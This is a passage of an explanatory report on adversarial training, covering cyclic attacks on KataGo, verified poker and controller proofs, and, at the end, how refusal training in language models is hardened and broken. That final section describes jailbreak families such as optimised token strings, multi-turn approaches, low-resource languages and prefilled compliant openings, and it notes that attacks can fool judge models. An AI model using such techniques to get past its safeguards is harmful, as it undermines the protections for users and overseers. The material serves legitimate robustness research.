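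These advantages are much weaker for phishing. One convincing message may be enough to steal a password, and the victim may not notice until the attacker has used it. Retraining the filter afterwards protects other people from similar messages but doesn't undo the theft. It would be an even worse remedy where a single failure is intolerable.

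## Why do superhuman Go programs still lose to weak adversaries?

Superhuman Go programs lose to weak adversaries because they badly misjudge some positions that rarely come up in normal play. They learn mainly by playing against themselves, which probably gives them too little practice with such positions. Developers have used adversarial training to teach KataGo, a leading program, to handle particular attacks, but researchers have kept training new adversaries that beat it.

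### Why Go should favour the defender

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons to expect that a Go program would be easier to defend than most systems. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from each turn, whereas a spammer can write any message. The best programs also play far better than people. And since every opponent is trying to win, making a program robust shouldn't weaken its ordinary play, whereas robust image classifiers lose accuracy on unaltered images.

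KataGo is so strong that even the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, took a two-stone head start when he played it in July 2026. He won by two games to one. According to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), Shin had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds.

Even so, nobody expects a Go program to play perfectly, because the game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Tseng and colleagues therefore use more modest standards. One is that a program should never lose through a blunder that a reasonably skilled person would avoid. Another is that extra search should quickly correct its mistakes. They also measure how much computation an attacker needs to train a successful adversary. For an adversary that wins at least half its games, this is

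$$R(\pi)=\min\{\,C(a)\;:\;\Pr(a\text{ beats }\pi)\ge \tfrac12\,\}.$$

Here π is the program under attack, a is an adversary that uses no more computation per move than π, and C(a) is the computation needed to train it. Any successful attack gives only an upper limit on R, because someone may later find one that takes less computation to train. The computation used to train π is also an upper limit, since a copy of π would win half the time. An adversary trained with only a small fraction of that computation probably exploits a specific weakness.

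### How KataGo learns

David Wu created KataGo, which appeared in 2019 and became the strongest publicly available Go program. Wu explains how it works in *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview Go Magic published in March 2026. Given a board position, a neural network lists promising moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. KataGo then runs a search that tries out those moves, evaluates the resulting positions with the network, and chooses a move that is usually better than the network's first suggestion.

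KataGo then plays many games against itself with this search, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose. A better network makes the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from.

Researchers measure search in "visits", each of which adds one position to the tree of possible continuations. With a single visit, KataGo just follows its network. The version from December 2023 is already superhuman at 64 visits per move.

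Superhuman Go programs can lose to weak adversaries even after playing tens of millions of games against themselves. This may be surprising, since self-play is much like adversarial training, with each side trying to exploit the other's mistakes. Idealised versions of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

### The cyclic attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested that expectation by training adversaries to beat one particular opponent. Their threat model let the attacker run KataGo's network on any position, but not read its parameters or follow its gradients. The training worked as follows:

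1. Start with an untrained network and have it play against a fixed copy of KataGo.
2. Choose the adversary's moves by searching ahead, using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. Train the adversary only on its own moves, so that it learns to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
4. Once the adversary wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo or give KataGo more search.

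A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of its games this way against a version of KataGo that played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

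Repeating the attack on the protected program produced a much stronger adversary. It encourages KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it all at once. This is called a cyclic attack, after the shape of the ring. KataGo could prevent it by capturing the small group first, but its estimated chance of winning often stays above 99% until one move before the ring is captured.

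The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo plays far beyond human level. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. These win rates are lower bounds on KataGo's exploitability.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. KataGo beats those amateurs, so the three form a loop like rock, paper and scissors. Some earlier research had suggested that such loops become rarer as players of games like Go get stronger.

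People can use the strategy too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the adversary's games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Others have since used the attack against several more leading programs, so the problem isn't limited to KataGo.

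### Training from attack positions

From December 2022, 0.08% of the self-play games in KataGo's training started from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. Wu later added positions that online players had found, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

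Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions, which had more than twice as much of this training. The table combines their results with the earlier ones.

| KataGo version | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| June 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | Original cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
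| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Second cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Second cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | "Gift" | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Second cyclic | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Third cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Third cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |

The "gift" adversary, which doesn't use rings, sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture a stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would recreate an earlier board position. The adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed lost. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves forbidden for this reason. After Tseng and colleagues reported the problem, Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so adversarial training had probably left an existing weakness in place rather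 than created a new one.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift adversary and the second cyclic adversary to KataGo's training. The results for May 2024 show that this stopped both almost completely. But Tseng and colleagues then trained the third cyclic adversary, which builds a larger, longer ring. They report that the attackers' win rate recovered from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computation used to train the defended program. They don't state how much search KataGo used for the 92% figure, and the win rates at high search were lower.

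Most of the KataGo computation behind that 8% went into learning ordinary Go, not into the defence, and the adversary's share includes training inherited from earlier adversaries. The adversary used the equivalent of 3,671 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU, but only 293 of those went into adapting it to the May 2024 network. The researchers stopped while its win rate was still rising. So someone who already had an older adversary needed little extra computation to beat the new defence.

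### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers used few attack positions because they also wanted to preserve its ordinary strength. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive method called iterated adversarial training. In each round, they first trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary, with KataGo playing 18% of its games against a fixed copy of that adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

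After nine rounds, the defended program lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. It also still resisted adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because all the earlier games stayed in its training data. The hardened Android malware detectors, by contrast, lost much of their resistance after ordinary updates.

New adversaries still beat the defended program. The last one in the series, which the program had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training this adversary took, in total, 26% of the computation used to train the defended program. Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary from an early starting point that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. Without access to the defended program's intermediate versions, it learned another form of the cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits. Its training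 took about 5% of the computation used to train the defended program.

The final adversary beat every version of the program, even when the program used a lot of search. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight had done poorly against the programs they were trained to beat, but given the final result, they had probably become stuck during training. If the researchers had stopped after one of those rounds, the defence might have looked strong.

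This way of training for robustness also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go, though robustness and strength may not conflict in principle. With both programs using 4,096 visits, the undefended version from which the series started beat the final defended version in 66% of games.

### Replacing the network with a transformer

Another possible cause was the design of KataGo's network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs use, or probably use, convolutional networks, which process the board through small neighbourhoods of points. Such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and the rule might fail for a large ring. Transformers can compare distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images.

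Their program played at roughly the level of top human professionals at 32,768 visits, which the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, calls "just shy of superhuman". It won two of three games against professionals. But when they adapted the cyclic adversary to play against it, the adversary won 78% of games even at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, also won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

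This result rules out convolution as a necessary cause. It is weaker evidence of how well a transformer as strong as KataGo would resist the attack, because this program was trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 20,000 for KataGo. Its adversary had used 2,632 GPU-days in total, most of them from the original attack on KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also accept that a much deeper transformer might solve the problem.

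### What the defences gained

The defended programs were harder to beat. Except for the transformer, they rarely lost to the attacks they had trained on. Training an attack that succeeded at 4,096 visits also took more compute. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, the third cyclic adversary 3,671, and the last adversary of the nine-round series 7,337. These figures are upper limits on what an attack needs, so the true increase may be smaller. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the organisation FAR.AI, also reports that the new adversaries needed more training than the one that beat the undefended KataGo.

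More search also helped the defended programs against some adversaries. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and training it further didn't raise that rate. The original adversary, by contrast, had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at high search. But at low search, the nine rounds of adversarial training may have helped very little. The same new adversary was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended program.

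Across the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. A defender can therefore fix a known attack with relatively little computation, but someone has to find the attack first. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, and they recommend research into finding attacks with less computation. Wang and colleagues had similarly thought that, after much more adversarial training, attacking KataGo might take too much computation to be practical. The nine rounds don't disprove this, because the adversaries developed from one another and all used cyclic attacks.

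All of the defended programs still made blunders that people avoid. An amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time by capturing the group inside the ring or by not offering the gift. A human expert also managed to carry out several of the attacks on the defended programs.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is a lack of variety in self-play. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same strength and habits. If neither side tends to build rings, neither learns to attack or defend them, and the program can misjudge rings badly and still win half its games.

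In Wu's account, networks seem to learn shortcuts from ordinary groups of stones and apply them to groups that form a loop, where they give the wrong answer. An important question in Go is whether a group has two "eyes", which are enclosed spaces that the opponent can't fill. Some apparent eyes are false, because the opponent can eventually force the group to fill them. Players often use a similar shortcut to judge an eye in the middle of the board, which is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This rule can fail when a group forms a loop, because stones that look disconnected may be connected around the loop.

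Adding examples helps, but there are many cases to cover. Rings differ in size, in the number of empty points around them, and in the kinds of eyes they contain, and several groups may be fighting at once. Wu notes that people can usually grasp the idea from a few examples, while networks seem to need examples of many combinations. This would explain why KataGo learned to handle one ring and then lost to another that looks much the same to a person.

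The evidence for the self-play explanation is still indirect. Tseng and colleagues reached it largely by ruling out convolution, and they acknowledge that the weakness may come from deep learning more generally. A direct test would be to train an equally strong Go program against a varied population of opponents, then train new adversaries against it. A lack of variety in self-play would be a much less convincing explanation if those adversaries also won with rings.

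### KataGo's robustness in 2026

KataGo has continued to improve since these tests. Its public training site lists more than 95 million training games and strong new networks added in March and April 2026. In the summer, the project also released transformer-based networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, but reports no tests against cyclic attacks.

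In the March 2026 interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he called the underlying problem "still unsolved", because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on every position of this kind.

In August 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* that former world champion Ke Jie said people could beat top programs by playing in a deliberately senseless way, even after giving them a nine-stone handicap. That sounds like the cyclic attack, but the report doesn't identify a program version or a recent game, so Ke may have been describing the earlier discoveries.

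Researchers do not appear to have published a test of the 2026 networks against a new adversary trained to beat them. Those networks may be considerably more robust than the 2024 networks, especially with a lot of search. But the evidence so far shows only that KataGo handles most known cyclic positions, and its earlier versions also did well against known attacks before losing to new adversaries.

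## Where has training against an adversary ended in a proof?

Training against an adversary has ended in a proof for one kind of poker and for small control systems, such as a simulated drone or robot arm. For poker, researchers calculated that even the best possible opponent could win almost nothing from their program. For the controllers, verifiers proved that the system stays safe or settles into a stable state from every starting point in a region. Both cases count as adversarial training only in a broad sense, and both guarantees came from an exact check of the finished program.

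### Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors

A strategy's exploitability is the difference between what the best possible opponent gains against it and the value of the game, which is what each side can secure with perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors that value is zero, because neither player has an advantage.

Suppose the loser of each game pays the winner one point, and a player chooses rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 points per game. Always playing rock gains nothing, and always playing scissors loses 0.1. No mix of the three does better than always playing paper, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.1. A player who chooses each option a third of the time loses nothing on average to any opponent.

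An opponent who picks at random would only break even against the first strategy, so games against one wouldn't reveal the weakness. Checking every possible reply does reveal it, and rock-paper-scissors has only three.

### How regret minimisation limits exploitability

Regret is how much more a player would have earned by always choosing a particular action. If a player chooses rock and loses to paper, the result is −1. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so the regret is 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total regret R so far, ignoring negative totals:

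$$p(a)=\frac{\max(R(a),0)}{\sum_{a'}\max(R(a'),0)}$$

In the next game, the player therefore chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. The average regret per game shrinks towards zero as the games go on, whatever the opponent does.

If two players both use this method, their average strategies become hard to exploit. Let u(a, b) be what player A wins from player B with strategies a and b, and let ā and b̄ be the average strategies they have used. A's average regret is what the best fixed strategy would have won against B's play, minus what A actually won. B's regret has the same form. Whatever A won, B lost, so the actual winnings cancel when the two regrets are added:

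$$r_A+r_B=\max_a u(a,\bar b)-\min_b u(\bar a,b)$$

The first term on the right is the most that anyone could win against B's average strategy, and the second is the least that A's average strategy can win. The value of the game lies between them, so their difference is the sum of the two average strategies' exploitabilities. If each player's average regret is 0.01, neither average strategy has an exploitability above 0.02. The players' current strategies may still cycle, as the spammer's and the filter's did in Dalvi and colleagues' game.

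Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) extended the method to games with many decisions and hidden cards in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. Their algorithm, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), treats everything a player knows at one moment as a decision point. In poker, that means the player's own cards, the shared cards and the bets so far. The algorithm repeats three steps:

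1. At each decision point, calculate what each action would earn on average, given both players' current strategies and the cards the opponent might hold.
2. Weight the result by the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to this point if the player had tried to reach it. This "if" makes the regret counterfactual.
3. Add the regrets to the running totals and use regret matching to update the strategy at that point.

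Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate decision points. Reducing regret at every point therefore reduces exploitability.

### Heads-up limit hold'em

*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) used a faster version, CFR+, which resets negative regret totals to zero so an action that did badly at first can quickly come back into use. In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, two players bet in fixed amounts. The game has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, or 1.4 × 10¹³ after combining those that differ only by a swap of suits. The computation ran for 68 days on 4,800 processor cores, and the compressed regrets took up about 11 terabytes.

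The best possible opponent can win an average of only 0.000986 big blinds per game against the finished strategy. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand, and a player who always folds loses 0.75 big blinds per game. The researchers had aimed for less than 0.001. Luck has such a large effect in poker that, at that level, someone who played 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years still couldn't show with 95% confidence that the strategy was imperfect.

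An exact best-response calculation established that figure. Once the program's strategy is fixed, its opponent faces a one-player problem. The calculation works backwards from the end of the game, choosing the opponent's most profitable action at every decision point, so the result covers every possible opponent. The theorem about CFR could not have provided this guarantee, because its limit on regret grows with the number of decision points. After the 1,579 rounds the researchers ran, that limit would still have allowed enormous losses.

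The program can still lose a hand, or many in a row, when it gets bad cards. Its guarantee covers its average result over all possible deals against the worst-case opponent.

CFR+ is adversarial in that each side keeps adapting to the other, but it doesn't search for situations where the current strategy fails. It updates every decision point in every round, including those the strategy already handles well. The finished strategy is also a table with an entry for each decision point, so it never has to generalise to unfamiliar ones. KataGo's network does have to generalise, and researchers beat it by steering games into positions that were rare in its self-play.

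### Larger poker games

In no-limit hold'em, players choose how much to bet, which raises the number of decision points to more than 10¹⁶⁰, too many to store in a table. *DeepStack*, by Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), describes a program that looks a few moves ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the situations that result. The researchers proved that the program's exploitability stays low if the network's error is small in every situation. However, they could measure the error only on samples, so the theorem doesn't give the actual program a numerical guarantee.

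DeepStack's developers couldn't calculate an exact best response to its play, so they tested it against a simplified opponent that looks for profitable bets. That opponent had won more than 3 big blinds per game from earlier programs, four times what those programs would have lost by always folding, but it lost to DeepStack. The result is good evidence of progress, although such an opponent, like the adversaries trained against KataGo, can give only a lower bound on exploitability.

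With three or more players, even an exact solution would guarantee much less. The argument from regret depends on one player winning whatever the other loses. In a larger game, one opponent's mistake may benefit another opponent at the program's expense, and two opponents may cooperate. Brown and Sandholm (2019) reported in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* that their program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. They had no proof that it would hold up against all opponents, and they judged it by its results in play.

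### Lyapunov functions

A controller repeatedly measures the state of a system and chooses an action. For a pendulum, the state is its angle and speed, and the action is a push. The controller should bring the system to a target state, such as hanging still or balancing upright, and keep it there.

Checking every path that the system could take would be impossible, because there are infinitely many. A Lyapunov function avoids this by assigning each state a number, V, that works like a store of energy. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If it falls by at least a fixed share at every step, the system must approach the target. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), states the condition as

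$$V(g(x))\le(1-\kappa)\,V(x),$$

where x is the current state, g(x) is the next one and κ is a positive number. A proof about single steps therefore settles what happens over any number of steps.

A simple example is a system whose state is one number, x, with a target of zero. At each step the controller subtracts k times x, so the next state is x − kx. V is defined as x². If k is 2.5, the controller overshoots. A state of 1 becomes −1.5 and V rises from 1 to 2.25, so x = 1 is a counterexample to the claim that V falls at every step. If k is 0.5, the next state is half of x, so V falls to a quarter of its previous value for every x except zero, where the system is already on target. This algebra covers infinitely many states, which no number of trial runs could do.

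For most systems, researchers can prove this only within some region around the target, usually the set of states where V is below a chosen level. Because V keeps falling, it can't rise above that level, but the proof must also show that the system never leaves the area the verifier checked. The certified region is part of the region of attraction, which is the set of all states from which the system reaches the target.

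### Training on a verifier's counterexamples

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained a controller and a neural network for V together. They alternated between a learner and a "falsifier", which was the verifier dReal:

1. The learner starts from a standard linear controller and a random network for V.
2. It measures how badly the pair violates the Lyapunov conditions on a sample of states, and adjusts both by gradient descent.
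3. The falsifier searches the whole region for a state that violates the conditions.
4. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its training data and returns to step 2. If the falsifier proves that none exists, the loop ends.

In the one-number example, the learner might begin with k = 2.5. The verifier returns the counterexample x = 1, where V changes by (1 − k)² − 1 = 1.25. The slope of this expression with respect to k is 3, so a gradient step of size 2/3 lowers k by 2, to 0.5. The verifier then finds no more counterexamples, and training stops.

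Chang and colleagues' method is much closer to adversarial training than CFR+ is, because the learner trains on states where the current controller fails. They describe the task as a min-max problem, like the one Mądry and colleagues set for image classifiers. In the inner maximization, PGD may miss a harmful change to an image, whereas dReal never misses a state that violates the conditions. dReal may return a false counterexample because of its numerical tolerance, but this only gives the learner an extra training example. The proof leaves out a tiny ball around the target, where rounding errors would interfere with the check.

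Chang and colleagues used the method for landing a drone, steering a wheeled vehicle along a path and balancing robots with several joints, and certified larger regions than standard methods did. In most cases only V was a neural network and the controller was linear. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) later used neural networks for both. Both studies included a system with six state variables. But Yang, Hu and colleagues wrote in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) that training on these systems took hours and the certified regions were small.

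### Counterexamples that the attack search missed

Yang and colleagues compared an attack search with a verifier on the same networks. They wanted to prove that a system would never break a safety rule, such as a limit on a drone's tilt. A neural network marked the states from which the controller could keep the system safe indefinitely. The marking was valid only if every marked state obeyed the rule and the controller took the system from each marked state to another marked state.

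The researchers first trained the network on random states. They then trained it adversarially, using a modified version of PGD that could find many counterexamples at once. Ordinary PGD often got stuck at the edge of the marked region, so they made the search turn and follow the edge. When the search found hardly any more counterexamples, they ran a verifier. If the verifier found a counterexample, they trained the network on it and continued.

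| Task | State variables | Training after the first stage | Verifier runs | Time for final proof | Safe states covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a mass along a line | 2 | 29 s | 1 | 0.5 s | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 31 s | 1 | 4 s | 96% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 175 s | 1 | 12 s | 91% |
| Keeping a car in its lane | 4 | 185 s | 4 | 1 s | 75% |
| Drone moving in a plane | 4 | 55 s | 1 | 3 s | 91% |
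| Pole on a cart | 4 | 83 s | 1 | 172 s | 40% |
| Point mass avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 322 s | 4 | 48 s | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 334 s | 2 | 312 s | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 854 s | 15 | 6 s | 40% |

All nine tasks ended in a proof. In five of them, adversarial training had already removed every counterexample, and the verifier confirmed it. In the other four, the verifier found violations after the attack search had found none, so stopping at the search would have left an unsafe system. For the robot arm, the verifier found such violations 14 times before the fifteenth run succeeded.

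The last column gives the estimated share of safe states that the network marked as safe. Training on counterexamples tends to shrink the marked region, because the network can satisfy the conditions by marking fewer states. In some experiments the region disappeared. The researchers countered this by rewarding the network for adding states that obey the rule and lead into the region in one step.

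Yang and colleagues don't guarantee that their method will end in a proof. The search may keep finding counterexamples that training can't remove, or the verifier may run out of time. Without their technique for making networks easier to verify, checking a small network for a system with four state variables could take over two hours.

Their study also fits the term "adversarial training" only loosely, because the controllers never changed. Eight were fixed linear formulas, and the robot dog's was a neural network trained beforehand. Adversarial training improved only the map of where each controller is safe. The map is still valuable, because a system can use it to decide when to switch to a safe backup controller. An earlier team had used an unverified map in this way on a real robot dog. Yang and colleagues found a state that this map marked as safe but from which the dog went on to break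 the safety rule.

### Verified controllers since 2025

Running a verifier in every round is slow, so researchers often use a faster search during training and leave the proof until the end. *PolarNet* (2026) notes that several methods pair a learner with a falsifier, and that one of them sped up training by finding counterexamples with PGD. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) also collects adversarial examples, each combining a state with a setting of the system's parameters. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), the first stage produces a controller that almost works, and counterexample training then removes the remaining violations inside the estimated region of attraction.

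Li and colleagues point out that counterexample training often needs a carefully chosen starting point and may produce a network that is hard to verify. They recommend certified training, which divides the state space into boxes and trains on the verifier's bounds for each box, much as some image classifiers train on interval bounds. For a drone moving in two dimensions, verification was five times faster after certified training than after counterexample training. Counterexamples can still serve as additional training data.

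*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) reduces what the verifier has to prove by using a network design that makes V positive everywhere except at the target. The method can also enlarge the certified region after training without changing the networks. The paper leaves systems with more state variables to future work. Other recent research also deals with small systems. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), dReal proved that a neural controller would hold an iron ball at a chosen height in a system with three state variables.

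Having few variables helps because a verifier can split the state space itself into boxes, which is impractical for images. Halving the range of each of six variables gives only 64 boxes, and α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands at once. The α,β-CROWN team also reports, in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that a new technique cut the running time for neural Lyapunov functions by more than half.

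The 2026 competition included several control benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety maps from Yang and colleagues' tasks | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Lyapunov function for a drone | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 | 16 |

These results are from α,β-CROWN, which settled every question. The safety maps included networks from before and after the removal of counterexamples, which probably explains the even split. For the drone, each question covered the states between two levels of V, and the time limit averaged under half a minute. Only one other tool, Vibecheck, proved any of the 68 true properties. The aircraft questions are narrower because they cover only a network's advice at one moment, not whether following that advice over time prevents a collision.

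The cruise control results contradict each other. Two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one of them must have reported a counterexample to a property that α,β-CROWN reported as proved. Rounding may be the cause, since Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition did not penalise a counterexample that fell short of violating the property by up to 0.0001. Even so, a controller with a result that close has almost no safety margin.

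### Game rules and equations of motion

Bowling and colleagues' proof for poker assumes a standard deck, fixed bet sizes and an opponent who can't see the program's cards. These assumptions are rules of the game, so the mathematical model is exact. An opponent who cheated by looking at the program's cards would beat it, but the proof doesn't cover cheating.

A proof about a controller holds only for the equations of motion it assumes, and those equations only approximate a real machine. In the one-number example, a verifier can prove that k = 0.5 works. But if the real motor is five times as strong as the equations assume, each correction is 2.5 times x instead of 0.5 times x, and the system moves further from its target at every step.

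Researchers can include some of this uncertainty in the proof. Li and colleagues give a version of the Lyapunov condition for a system under continual outside disturbance. With k = 0.5 and a disturbance of up to 0.1 at each step, x may never settle at zero, but once it is within 0.2 of zero it stays within that range. This weaker guarantee holds as long as the real disturbances stay within the assumed limit.

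Replacing the equations of motion with a neural network adds another approximation. Yang and colleagues did this so that their verifier could handle the tasks with nonlinear motion, and they acknowledge that their proofs apply to the approximated systems. The drone in the 2026 competition also moved according to a small neural network trained to imitate the usual equations.

Cameras make an accurate model even harder to obtain, because a proof needs a mathematical description of what the camera might see. One competition benchmark concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The benchmark replaces the camera with an image generator that takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that stand for changes in the surroundings. Several verifiers settled all 60 claims, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to one. But the proofs cover only images that the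 generator can produce, and a real runway may look different.

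## Does training language models to refuse hold against new attacks?

Training a language model to refuse harmful requests has usually failed against attackers who adapt to the defence. In October 2025, researchers broke twelve published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. Some methods from 2026 do much better. One kept newly trained jailbreak attackers to a success rate of 0% or 1% on three models, but it did worse on two others and much worse against prompt injection. None of these methods has been proven to work against every prompt an attacker could write.

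### How refusal training works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the prompt and the text so far. In refusal training, developers collect harmful requests and train the model to refuse them. They can use supervised fine-tuning, where they supply a refusal for each request and make its tokens more probable, or reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own responses and training makes the safe ones more probable.

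To harden the model, developers can add attacks to this training. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, write the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\tilde{x}\in A(x)}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})}\,h(x,y)\right].$$

Here x is a harmful request, A(x) is the set of prompts the attacker can make from it, and y is a response from the model π with parameters θ. The function h equals 1 if y helps with x and 0 if it doesn't. The formula has the same structure as the min-max objective for images.

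Supervised refusals train the model only on the text of the refusal, not on what to do once it has begun to comply. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that two models can have the same training loss even though one always reverts to refusing after a compliant opening and the other never does. The proof treats the probabilities at different points in a response as independent, whereas in a real network they share parameters. But the researchers also saw refusal training fall short in practice. One hardened model almost always refused when it wrote the whole response itself, but it no longer refused directly when they supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. Instead, it mostly produced broken text, and it gave harmful help in a small share of cases.

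### Why text has no agreed set of allowed changes

Text has no equivalent of the pixel limit for images. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while a translation can change every word and still ask for the same thing.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts jailbreaks into seven kinds, including token strings found by optimisation, small rearrangements of the text, persuasive framing, conversations that approach the goal over several turns, and the use of languages the model handles badly. Robustness to one kind doesn't imply robustness to another, so in practice A(x) contains whatever attacks the researchers thought to include.

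Even a narrow version of A(x) is too large to search completely. If a model has 100,000 possible tokens and the attacker may add 20 of them to a request, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible additions. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard attack, uses gradients to choose which tokens to try. Even so, its usual settings require 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise one addition, whereas PGD on an image often takes ten steps. Developers who want to search during training therefore need attacks that take less compute or a different space to search.

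The function h is also uncertain because another language model usually judges whether a response is harmful, and an attack may fool that judge instead of the model under test.

### Three ways to harden a model

The most direct method searches over text for attack prompts and trains the model on them. One version, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a second language model to generate many different harmful prompts, then searches for changes to each that make the model being trained more likely to comply.

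Latent adversarial training searches over a network's internal activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, give the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where f is the part of the network before the chosen layer and g is the rest. Activations can change by any small amount, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels. The researchers' hope was that a failure might be easy to trigger from inside the network even when nobody can find the prompt that causes it. However, some of the altered activations correspond to no real prompt, and a real jailbreak may change the activations by more than ε.

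Casper and colleagues' early tests gave mixed results. They scored each method on the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness to attacks absent from training. Latent training improved this score 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did on an image classifier, but only 1.1% more on a text classifier. Ordinary adversarial training often left the image classifier more vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks than before.

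To build circuit breakers, developers collect harmful material and retrain the model so that its activations on this material move into an unrelated ("orthogonal") part of the activation space, as Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) explain in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. This training doesn't involve searching for attacks. If it worked for all harmful content, the model couldn't produce a useful harmful answer however an attacker asked for it.

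### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

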